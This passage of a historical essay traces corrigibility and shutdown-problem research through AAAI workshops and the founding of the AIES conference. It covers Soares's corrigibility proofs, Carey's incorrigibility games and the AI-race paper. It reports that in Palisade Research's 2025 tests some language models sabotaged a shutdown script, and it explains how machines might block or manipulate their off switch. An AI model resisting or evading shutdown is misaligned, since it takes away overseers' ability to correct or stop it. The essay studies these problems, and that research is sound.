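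Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". The example of the coin and the arm is harmless, but a machine in charge of something important could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

They thought the coin problem might be fixable if the machine calculated what *would* happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. The problem with new machines looked harder, because it comes from the compensation that makes the method work. Armstrong's original version avoided it, but its machine acts on false beliefs and so accepts bad bets. The requirements also conflict. A machine that pursues *N* exactly as if the button did not exist will do nothing to keep the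 button working, while one that protects the button above all else might use up its resources checking it repeatedly.

Finally, nobody had defined shutdown precisely. A program on one computer can save its state and turn off the power, but a machine halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped immediately. If it dismantled the building first, parts of the machine would have to keep running for days. Soares and colleagues found no solution and suggested that one might require giving up utility functions.

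Their proofs still hold, but they apply to a machine whose utility function someone has written down. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are neural networks that companies train on text, human feedback and practice tasks, so engineers have no function *N* to add a correction to. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. Some models still sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, occasionally even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Training that rewards models for completing tasks may be enough to give them this incentive to avoid shutdown, which Soares and colleagues described.

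The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that the difficulty extends well beyond one formula, because machines that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. He proposed training them to have no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. The first tests of this idea used small programs in simulated grids. Developers of the leading models mostly try to train them to accept correction, and monitor them in case the training has failed.

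### Dietterich's address on robustness

Dietterich devoted his presidential address at AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix, Arizona, to the different problem of how a machine can act safely when it does not know enough about the world. He published the written version as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), extending the title of an essay by Marvin Minsky, who had died shortly before the address.

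The question had become urgent because AI was improving. The error rate of Google's speech recogniser had fallen from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015, and such results were encouraging companies and governments to use AI where mistakes could kill people or cause huge losses. Dietterich thought the technology was not yet robust enough for self-driving cars, surgery, stock trading, the power grid or weapons. He opposed using autonomous weapons in battle without strong guarantees that the people and machines together would be robust, and believed a treaty banning such weapons would be safer.

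His main distinction, taken from a familiar phrase, was between *known unknowns* and *unknown unknowns*. Known unknowns are uncertainties that a system's model includes, such as the chance of rain, while unknown unknowns are things the model leaves out. Every model leaves something out, because nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to work. To predict that a car will start, a complete model would need to include fuel, battery power, and the absence of a potato in the tailpipe. Even if someone could build a model of everything, it would be a bad idea, since more complex models need more training data to reach the same accuracy.

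Dietterich then collected eight ideas that AI researchers were already pursuing, four for each kind of ignorance:

| Idea | Aimed at | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | Known unknowns | Choose the plan that does best when an imaginary opponent alters uncertain quantities within a fixed budget |
| Regularisation | Known unknowns | Penalise complicated models, so that small changes in the data do not change the predictions much |
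| Risk-sensitive objectives | Known unknowns | Improve the worst outcomes, not the average |
| Robust inference | Known unknowns | Reach conclusions that hold under a whole range of probabilities |
| Detecting model failures | Unknown unknowns | Notice that a situation is unlike the training data and decline to decide |
| Causal models | Unknown unknowns | Learn causes, which carry over to new places better than correlations do |
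| Portfolios | Unknown unknowns | Have several methods, so that another can take over if one fails |
| Expanding the model | Unknown unknowns | Give the system more knowledge, and keep testing it for errors |

The simplest evidence is for the portfolio idea. One program for logic puzzles chose among several existing solvers based on each puzzle's features. It solved 92% of a test set within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80%.

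Planning programs usually maximise the average result, which can hide a disaster. Dietterich's example was a conservation policy with a good average under which the species dies out a quarter of the time. The alternative is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. Suppose plan A returns 10 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time, while plan B always returns 7. Plan A has the better average, 9 against 7, but its worst 10% averages 0, so a planner that maximises CVaR at that level chooses plan B. In the case that Dietterich plotted, maximising CVaR raised the average of the worst 10% from 3.06 to 3.94 but considerably reduced the possible gain in the best outcomes.

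Planning this cautiously also protects against some errors in the planner's own probabilities. Dietterich cited a theorem by Shie Mannor and his colleagues about an opponent that can multiply the probability of any course of events by up to some factor. Planning against an opponent with a factor of 2 is the same as maximising the average of the worst half of outcomes. If the opponent doubles Plan A's chance of failure from 10% to 20%, for example, the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In the worst half of its original outcomes, one case in five is a failure, so the average is also 8.

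The protection covers only events to which the model assigns some probability, because doubling a probability of zero leaves it at zero. For everything else, Dietterich relied on the other four ideas, and his own results show that these still needed much improvement. His group at Oregon State University had trained a program to identify 54 kinds of freshwater insect from photographs. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program would have assigned every one of them to one of the 54 kinds. When the researchers let it decline to answer if its confidence was low, it still misclassified more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects and rejected more than 20% of the insects it knew. In an experiment with letters of the alphabet, a separate detector for unfamiliar objects did better than a confidence test. But to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half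 of the familiar ones, a rate that would make a self-driving car useless.

### Robustness and the shutdown problem

Some of the ideas in Dietterich's address would help control a superintelligence, though he did not discuss the subject there. A very capable machine would meet many situations that its makers had not foreseen, and it would be easier to control if it noticed when its model had failed and stopped to ask. Horvitz had wanted the same ability in 2014, when he listed research relevant to loss of control.

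In the worked example in *Corrigibility*, however, the machine blocks its button even though it understands its situation correctly, including the chance that its makers will press the button. Making it more cautious in Dietterich's sense could even make it worse. Suppose the penalty for blocking rises from 1 to 9, so that a machine that blocks the button gets 1 for certain. An ordinary machine without the correction term then leaves the button alone, since it expects 5. A machine that maximises the average of its worst half of outcomes blocks it, because the worst half consists entirely of shutdowns, which are worth 0. Caution protects whatever the machine's objective counts as good, so if the objective counts shutdown as a loss, caution makes shutdown more difficult. Portfolios are very useful when the machine's goal is right, but they also make the machine hard to stop when the goal is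 wrong, because it always has another way to reach it.

Dietterich's list of what robustness requires included protection against cyberattack, mistakes by human operators, and badly specified goals, the last of which he called a particularly serious form of human error. In his address he set these aside to concentrate on errors and gaps in a system's model of the world. This was a reasonable limit for one lecture, and the systems of 2016 were failing mostly through such errors. But badly specified goals were the item on the list most relevant to superintelligence. The address therefore followed the priorities of his October 2015 article with Horvitz and left the study of the long-term risk to others. A Future of Life Institute grant programme partly funded his work.

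### Phoenix, 2016

Others took up the question of goals that week at the second ethics workshop, renamed AI, Ethics and Society and held at the Phoenix conference on 13 February 2016. Seven people edited its papers, among them Walsh, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, according to RankDBLP. Its topics included "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity", according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016). Seven years earlier the panel's chairs had presented such extremes mainly as the hopes and fears of lay people.

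Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers*, one of the eleven papers, proposed a different answer to the fragility of optimisation that Dietterich described. He had warned that the plan that looks best on paper often lies where the model is most likely to be wrong. Taylor's machine ranks the actions people would ordinarily take by its utility function and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, rather than choosing the best plan. An action that people would almost never take therefore remains unlikely. With that cutoff, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the machine picked from the ordinary range without ranking, whatever mistake the utility function contains. This guarantee is useful for modest tasks, but it is much weaker when a single rare action could be catastrophic or when the ordinary range contains nothing good enough.

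Conn (2016) reported in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* that the most disputed talk was Walsh's, on why the singularity may never happen. Walsh pointed out that people know far more than their ancestors did but learn no faster, and that a new language is as hard to learn as ever. If people cannot teach themselves to learn faster, he saw no reason to expect that machines would. The comparison is weak because people cannot redesign their brains, whereas engineers already change how machines learn. His objection to the weak step in Good's argument, that the gains might keep shrinking, was stronger.

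Audience members objected during and after the talk. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh's claim that a singularity might not happen was consistent with the audience's claim that it might. He added that anyone who is unsure should do research and plan ahead. Walsh expected superintelligent machines, but not an intelligence explosion, and he ended with his worries about weapons and jobs.

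Researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute gave the afternoon's talks. They included Manuela Veloso, a member of the 2009 panel, and Soares and Paul Christiano, who worked on keeping very capable systems under human oversight. Others dealt with problems in existing software. Fuxin Li described how changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make a program misidentify it. On the closing panel of the 2016 workshop, AAAI's president discussed the next steps for safety research with Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, who had presented a paper on the ways AI might become dangerous. AAAI had invited nobody from Soares's institute to join its presidential panel in 2008.

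### San Francisco, 2017

Walsh chaired the third workshop, on 4 February 2017 in San Francisco, with a committee that included Joanna Bryson. The list of topics in AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* no longer included the line about a threat to humanity. It now included value alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves or affects. None of the listed speakers was from MIRI. Milind Tambe, a member of the 2009 panel, gave an invited talk on how AI can do social good.

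The programme still covered control, in a talk called "The Off Switch" by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. They approached the shutdown problem through the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Acting has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets its owner decide, the owner allows it in the good case and switches the robot off in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, without anyone having to add a correction term.

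The result depends on the owner knowing which case is the real one, and on the robot being uncertain about the goal itself. Soares and colleagues had raised the second point as an objection two years earlier. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no uncertainty about the goal. A paper on incorrigibility at the first AIES conference, a year after the San Francisco workshop, examined the same weakness.

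The closing panel, on value alignment, consisted of Walsh, Russell, Vincent Conitzer and Matthias Scheutz. Like the programme as a whole, it allowed speakers to raise long-term risk within a wider discussion of how machines should behave. This breadth made long-term risk easier for most AAAI members to accept as a subject, but it also let a speaker discuss value alignment without mentioning machines that might resist correction.

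### AAAI's ethics committee and the limits of a workshop

AAAI also had a new committee on the impact and ethics of AI, which Francesca Rossi co-chaired. She took part in the Phoenix panel and presented work in San Francisco on modelling ethical theories.

The committee did not settle who should speak for the field in public. In December 2015 Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues published *Who Speaks for AI?* in the newsletter of ACM's special interest group on AI. Their coauthors included Rossi, Russell, Walsh and Michael Littman, who had complained about press coverage of the open letter. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who were then leading AI100's first study, were also coauthors.

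A committee of AI researchers advising AAAI could not give economists, lawyers and philosophers a regular place to publish, and the workshops were not well suited to this either. AAAI deliberately kept its workshops small, with between 25 and 65 participants each in 2017 (Anderson, Barták et al., 2017, *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). Meanwhile, the organisers of the ethics workshop wrote in their announcements for both 2016 and 2017 that interest in such discussions was growing inside and outside the field.

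Later in 2017 AAAI and ACM invited papers for a separate conference, with a deadline of 31 October. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* lists Rossi as the programme co-chair for AI, alongside co-chairs for the workforce and for philosophy. Four of the six organisers of the San Francisco workshop (Walsh, Judy Goldsmith, Benjamin Kuipers and Paula Boddington) joined the programme committee (AIES, 2018). Russell also joined, as did two members of the 2009 panel, Selman and Tambe.

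## The founding of the AIES conference in 2018

AAAI and ACM created the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In their call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, they wrote that AI's growing reach was raising concerns about value alignment, bias, the handling of data, regulation and lost jobs. They argued that only a "multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort" could find the best responses, and said they had joined forces to look for them "in a scientific context".

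AAAI handled the logistics and supplied an audience, since AIES met just before AAAI's annual conference in the same New Orleans hotel. ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGAI, did much to fund and organise a student programme. Members of ACM's US public policy council also helped to develop the conference, according to ACM SIGAI's *AAAI-18* (2018).

### Four chairs for four fields

AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists a steering committee of five. Subbarao Kambhampati, then AAAI's president, represented AAAI, and Sven Koenig represented SIGAI. The others were Vincent Conitzer of Duke University, Bobby Schnabel of the University of Colorado Boulder, and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova. All five were computer scientists, and the other disciplines were represented among the programme chairs.

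Rossi was the chair for AI, and Jason Furman of Harvard, who had been President Obama's chief economist, was the chair for jobs. Gary Marchant of Arizona State University was the chair for law, a post that was still vacant when ACM SIGAI announced the conference. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price was the chair for philosophy. AIES did not explain why it divided the chairs by field, but in its call it promised reviewers from every relevant field "to ensure appropriate review". A computer scientist is a poor judge of whether a paper on liability is new. Each chair also hosted an invited speaker from their own field.

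The arrangement made up for the 2009 panel's lack of expertise outside computer science. It also brought in Price, who had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so came from the circles that AAAI had left out in 2008.

The call for papers listed twelve topics. "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" appeared between "AI for social good" and "Impact of AI on workforce", and the list also included value alignment, fairness, trust and law. AIES added no comment or caution to any of them, and invited papers on controlling AI as it would on any other research problem.

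The chairs also had to accommodate different publishing habits. Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, while economists and many philosophers publish in journals, some of which refuse results that have already appeared in conference proceedings. AIES therefore let authors print a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, provided the link would work for at least two years. Authors who had already published their results could take part only this way. Final versions were due after the meeting so that authors could use what they had heard there.

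Few people used the abstract option. Only four of the 61 papers listed in dblp's *AIES 2018* (2018) take up a single page, and most of their authors were computer scientists. One of the four, on matching kidney donors with patients, was also on the programme of AAAI's main conference that week. Few economists took part. Of the four fields with a chair, jobs was the only one without a session of papers, and Furman chaired two AI sessions instead.

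### Submissions, sponsors and the opening panel

AIES received 162 submissions and accepted 61, or 38%, according to its proceedings record (AIES 2019). Of the accepted papers, 32 were presented as talks and the other 29 only as posters. Registration sold out at more than 300 people, as Kuipers and Mattei (2018) reported in *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society*. That was several times the size of any AAAI workshop the year before. At least 65 students applied for 20 funded places.

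Six sponsors paid for students, invited speakers and social events, and kept the registration fee down. They were IBM's research division, DeepMind's ethics group, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University in New Orleans, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that aims to improve civilisation's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". The Partnership on AI, a body that brings together the leading AI companies, sponsored the prize for the best paper.

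Companies were therefore helping to pay for a meeting that judged their products, and IBM employed both Rossi and Nicholas Mattei, who ran the student programme. These ties are a reason for some caution, but half of the companies' prize went to a paper warning about the effects of competition in AI, including competition between industrial laboratories.

The conference opened on the evening of 1 February with a public panel at Tulane, "What will Artificial Intelligence bring? Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The auditorium was full. The panelists were Furman; the philosopher Paula Boddington of Oxford; Wendell Wallach of Yale, who had written a book about keeping technology under control; and Peter Stone, a member of AAAI's 2009 panel. The title presupposed that superhuman intelligence was coming, although Stone had chaired the 2016 AI100 panel, which thought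 a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. The guide's description of the Tulane panel did not mention superhuman intelligence and repeated the call's list of present concerns. According to Kuipers and Mattei, the discussion touched on all the major topics of the conference. The organisers evidently thought that superhuman intelligence would draw the public, but none of the panelists was best known for warning about it.

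### How many talks dealt with advanced AI

The next two days had eight sessions of four talks each. Each speaker had ten minutes, including questions, and the four speakers in a session then took questions together for twenty minutes. Invited talks and a panel on technical standards with the engineers' association IEEE took place between the sessions.

Two MIT researchers presented the Moral Machine, a website that had collected 40 million answers from three million people about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on AI in criminal justice. The economist Richard Freeman noted that frightening predictions about automation and jobs had been wrong before, but accepted that machines could now compete with people at a wider range of tasks.

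To find out how much of the programme dealt with long-term risk, one can count the talks whose main subject, judged by title and published description, was AI much more capable than the systems of 2018, or harm expected from such AI. Three of the 32 qualify:

| Session | Chair | Talk counted |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Furman | Ryan Carey on machines that ignore shutdown orders |
| Bias and fairness | Furman | None |
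| Responsibility | Marchant | None |
| Governance | Marchant | Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on an AI race |
| Ethical issues and models | Rossi | None |
| Transparency and social good | Rossi | None |
| Ethics and policy | Price | Ross Gruetzemacher on AI strategy as a "super wicked" problem |
| Machine ethics | Price | None |

Counting Gruetzemacher's talk is a judgement call. It qualifies because "AI strategy" was then a common name for planning around very capable AI. A stricter rule that counted only talks on loss of control would leave only Carey's. A looser rule could add the other three governance talks and one on the moral status of intelligent machines, for a total of seven.

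Even seven is a smaller share than the five papers out of fourteen at AAAI's first ethics workshop in 2015. The reviewers are unlikely to be the reason, since the 44-member programme committee included Stuart Russell, Future of Life Institute co-founder Victoria Krakovna, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It seems more likely that few people submitted such papers, while research on bias, explanation and trust was growing quickly, but AIES published no breakdown of submissions by topic.

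### Carey on machines with the wrong model

Carey's paper responded to the argument behind the previous year's workshop talk on the off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, working with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, had shown that a robot unsure of what its owner wants has a reason not to disable its off switch.

Their argument belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine play a game as partners. Both score points according to the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals, so the machine has to infer them from what the person does. The mathematical results on the off switch assume that the machine reasons correctly from correct starting beliefs. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) pointed out that people need an off switch precisely when something has gone wrong, and that the fault may lie in those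 beliefs.

He demonstrated the problem with a series of small games. At each step a person recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to take it. The person is one of two equally likely kinds, and the machine does not know which. A bold plan is worth 2 to one kind and −50 to the other, while a cautious plan is worth 1 to both. Without further information, a sound machine values the bold plan at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24, so it chooses the cautious plan unless the person recommends otherwise.

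One machine in ten, however, has a sign error in its code. Where a correct machine calculates 2 − 52 = −50, the faulty one calculates 2 + 52 = 54. It still has no information about which kind of person it is serving, but its calculations now favor the bold plan over the cautious one for both kinds, so it follows the bold plan whatever the person recommends. One time in twenty, the machine is faulty and the person is the kind who gets hurt. That case alone lowers the average payoff by 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, more than the person can gain in all the other cases together. Even with the best possible recommendations, the average payoff of the game is −1.05.

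Carey then added an off switch, which the person can use partway through the bold plan for a result of 0. The faulty machine ignores the switch because it assumes that people give the best order more than 99% of the time. It also calculates that stopping is never best, so it must treat an order to stop as a mistake. A sound machine would conclude from the same order that it was serving the kind of person the plan would hurt. Uncertainty makes a machine obey only if the machine thinks it might be right to stop.

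Programmers could instead make the machine always shut down when told to, which helps. The person recommends the cautious plan and orders a shutdown if the machine has started the bold one. The nine sound machines in ten score 1 and the faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can carry out the bold plan without passing the off switch, it does so, because it would have to obey a shutdown order and people sometimes give orders by mistake.

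Carey tried several repairs, and each failed in its own way:

- If programmers make shutdown very rewarding, sound machines want it as much as faulty ones do. Every machine switches itself off, and the game is worth nothing.
- If shutdown pays what the machine would have expected to earn by carrying on, everything depends on trifles. The machine accepts the switch if avoiding it costs a little. If it can gain a little by avoiding the switch, for instance by putting the switch's parts to another use, the disaster returns.
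- If programmers keep the machine exactly indifferent, nothing determines what it will do. They could let the person break ties, but then the machine would defer at every step where shutdown was possible, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.
- If the machine must first spend a trial period obeying and checking how well it predicts the person's recommendations, it may pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose it cannot tell a good action from a bad one and files both under one name. It predicts the person perfectly, and once in charge it always does the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, nobody can ever switch it off.

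The second repair is a simple version of the correction method that Soares and colleagues had presented at AAAI's 2015 ethics workshop. Their theorem concerned a more careful version, so this failure does not contradict it, but it does show that the method's success depends heavily on the details.

Carey chose the numbers, so they are not estimates of how often machines will have such faults. The games prove only that the guarantee disappears when its assumption fails. But an ordinary mistake can make the assumption fail. In 2019 OpenAI reported that while it was training a language model on human ratings, a bug had reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had given their lowest scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write little else, and the researchers noticed only when the training had finished. Stopping that model was easy, because it had no way to resist.

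Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system was full of errors. He wanted the machine to have no reason to remove or ignore the module, and a slight reason to look after it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but did not do so, and his own games suggest that the hard part is removing the machine's reason to bypass the module. According to an attendee's notes (Abel 2018, *AAAI 2018 Notes*), Matthijs Maas argued in a talk that afternoon that accidents in complex, fast and opaque systems are inevitable, and that regulators cannot rely solely on automatic fail-safes or on a person in the loop.

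The problem is still open in a different form. Carey's faulty machine misreads the person, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a machine whose model is correct and whose evidence is limited. If the best action for the person's real goal is also a best action for some other goal, the machine cannot become certain of the real goal by watching the person take that action. Suppose the real goal has one best action, the rival goal has two, including that one, and the machine starts out thinking the goals equally likely. After seeing the action, it will be only two-thirds sure of the real goal.

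### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the AI race

Two papers shared the prize for best paper. One, by Rahul Iyer and five colleagues, presented a way to make the inner workings of a game-playing neural network visible to its users. The other was *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directed two neighbouring Cambridge centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Best Paper Award*, 2018). The field was small, and some roles overlapped awkwardly. Cave sat on the programme committee, which according to the call was to choose the winner, and Price had ties to both centres. Conferences normally keep committee members out of decisions on their own papers, and there is no sign that AIES did otherwise.

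The paper dates from November 2017, a few months after China's government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that companies were also competing, for a limited number of talented researchers. More and more people were describing all this as a race. In the talk, as Abel recorded it, they separated the dangers of the word from the dangers of the thing:

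1. Talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing. It gets in the way of broad debate, and it can start a real race.
2. A real race encourages developers to cut corners on safety, and it raises the risk of conflict between countries.
3. If somebody wins, power becomes concentrated, and the winner may abuse it or provoke a conflict.

The distinction matters because the three dangers have different remedies. People can stop calling AI development a race, but that would not end a real one. The danger of cutting corners is Vinge's old worry that competition would favour dangerous machines. It can arise without malice or even recklessness, because a developer who spends six months on thorough testing falls six months behind a rival who skips it. The danger from a winner would remain even if every machine were perfectly safe, so it is a different problem from Carey's.

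Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed instead describing AI as a project for the global good, a reason to cooperate on safety-critical systems, or something that earns public trust through responsible development. If many people share the power and the benefits, it matters less who develops the technology first. The argument is more convincing for benefits than for power, because spreading a dangerous capability also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

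They also warned researchers that talking about how powerful AI will be might be hazardous. This warning is uncomfortable for anyone concerned with long-term risk, because the case for taking superintelligence seriously rests on its enormous power, and the same claim could persuade a government that it must be the first to have it.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden administration officials came to believe after ChatGPT's release that very capable AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Nick Bostrom had made that phrase well known in a book about the dangers of superintelligence. The officials seem to have concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first. Companies seem to have found the race useful too. In 2024, opponents of a Californian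 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead.

Transformer's article presents the Chinese side as much less single-minded. China's main plan for AI aims to spread applications through the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, although the heads of several Chinese companies have said they are pursuing it. The article's writer and Ó hÉigeartaigh are co-authors, so the article does not independently confirm the 2018 paper.

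Ó hÉigeartaigh's position has become firmer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him saying that the story of an American race with China began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adopts his view but adds that China may feel compelled to start racing if the story becomes widely accepted, which was the first danger on the 2018 list.

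If he is right about the companies, their race can reduce safety even without a foreign rival. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already used Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work to argue that a race makes technical precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". It added that, in practice, an AI race had long been under way. Changing the vocabulary was therefore the weakest part of the 2018 proposals. Cooperation on safety-critical systems was stronger, because it would reduce what a careful developer loses by taking its time.

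### Kuipers and Mattei's retrospective

Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan and Mattei published their account in SIGAI's newsletter at the end of April 2018. Both had helped to organise the conference and presented papers there, so they had reason to judge it favourably. They called it "a resounding success" by attendance and described vigorous discussion throughout. Apart from giving the opening panel's title, they did not discuss superhuman intelligence, and they did not mention Carey's games or the argument about an AI race.

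At the end they compared AIES with the first IJCAI conference Kuipers attended, in 1973. Both meetings had been inspiring, and at both the papers were "all over the place", with many interesting results that often had "little connection to each other". AI had since grown into a large enterprise with great impact on society, so they expected the subjects of AIES to become more important too.

The comparison is fair to a new conference, but the lack of connection meant that the programme never put two related problems side by side. Carey had described how one programming error could leave people unable to stop a machine. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had described a pressure that would leave developers less time to find such errors. The two talks were on the same Friday, Carey's in the morning session on value alignment and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's in the afternoon session on governance. Carey's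 poster was up on Friday and theirs on Saturday.

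## AIES and AAAI's safety tracks since 2019

For its first three years, AIES met in the same city as AAAI's annual conference and at about the same time. Both conferences went online in 2021 because of the pandemic. AIES moved from winter to May that year and has met separately ever since.

| Year | Month | Place | With AAAI's conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | February | New Orleans | Yes |
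| 2019 | January | Honolulu | Yes |
| 2020 | February | New York | Yes |
| 2021 | May | Online | No |
| 2022 | August | Oxford | No |
| 2023 | August | Montreal | No |
| 2024 | October | San Jose, California | No |
| 2025 | October | Madrid | No |
| 2026 | October | Malmö, Sweden | No |

AIES grew slowly at first. Percentages in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) imply about 82 papers in 2018, 69 in 2019, 72 in 2020 and 98 in 2021. AIES accepted only 61 full papers in 2018, so the first figure probably includes student abstracts. AAAI published the 2025 proceedings in three issues totaling 2,944 pages, nearly all of them main-track papers, which suggests more than two hundred papers.

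The AIES call for papers also changed. In 2018 it listed twelve topics, including "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". The list in AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) has thirty entries under five headings, ranging from labour relations to the refusal of AI systems. Human-level AI is no longer listed, but control still appears in an entry on "control, alignment, and scalable oversight" and in a broader one on governance and security.

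For 2026 the organisers especially encouraged work "grounded in real-world AI deployments", which is hard to reconcile with research on machines that nobody has built. They also wrote that scale and institutional entrenchment increasingly drive AI's effects on society, more than technical choices alone. On that view, a coding error like the one in Ryan Carey's 2018 shutdown games is less central than the company that deploys the machine.

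### How much of AIES concerns long-term risk

Three of the 32 talks at the first AIES dealt mainly with AI much more capable than the systems of the day. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for later meetings. The closest source is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a study of 3,555 papers. Its ethics half has 833 papers from AIES and 942 from FAccT, ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its safety half has 1,780 papers, many of them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

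In a comparison of vocabulary in the safety and ethics papers, words for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers. Concerns about self-improving machines and about outsiders tampering with a machine's reward signals also appeared mostly there. Only the ethics papers covered subjects such as racial disparity, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions.

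Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the vocabulary mainly from titles and abstracts and did not separate AIES from FAccT, so their results do not show that AIES has ignored catastrophe. Fairness and machine learning dominated FAccT's first four years, according to *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), so the combined figures probably understate AIES's interest in long-term risk. But AIES supplied nearly half of the ethics papers, and if a tenth of its papers had been about superintelligence or loss of control, some of that vocabulary would have shown up. The share of AIES papers on these subjects has probably stayed small.

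### Prunkl and Whittlestone on a misleading distinction

By 2020 the words "near-term" and "long-term" had come to describe two groups of researchers as well as two sets of problems. Seth Baum had called the groups presentists and futurists, and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had proposed ways to bring them together. At the third AIES, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the distinction itself was causing some of the trouble. It lumps together four separate choices:

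| Dimension | Usually called near-term | Usually called long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harm on any scale | Very large-scale harm |

Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, a crude scoring program that entrenches an injustice for generations uses present capabilities but has a long-term impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases because neither group claimed them. They thought the middle of the range had been neglected too, such as what whole sectors of the economy might look like in five or ten years. They acknowledged that most of their own work fell in this neglected area.

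Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example of the confusion involves Oren Etzioni, a member of AAAI's 2009 panel. In 2016 he cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and concluded that they did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for worrying did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, which a survey about dates could not settle. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman had similarly cited slow progress to explain why there was no hurry.

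Prunkl and Whittlestone also separated disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. The first kind includes whether people alive today, or the worst off, have a stronger claim than future generations. The second includes how fast AI will improve. They asked researchers to state their assumptions and conferences to provide a place to debate them.

A few months later, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) reviewed the paper and called the divide "artificial", which goes too far. As Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged, the four dimensions are linked, because anyone looking for the largest possible harms will usually have to accept more speculation. The two groups therefore formed for a reason, and a funder cannot choose between them just by using clearer terms. The four dimensions can still help people who think they disagree about everything see that they differ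 on only one dimension.

### Does distant risk crowd out present harm?

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, wrote in 2016 that worries about superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The argument is that attention, money and political will are limited, and warnings about the end of humanity attract more of them than reports of biased parole scores. The people affected by biased scores also tend to have less influence than the people giving those warnings. Critics have since added that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works impressively well, whereas many systems already in use do not do what their sellers promise.

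The argument about products that don't work was strong against the software it targeted, such as the scoring programs public agencies bought, but it is much weaker against the leading models of 2026. Evidence that some products don't work also does little to rule out that others are dangerously capable.

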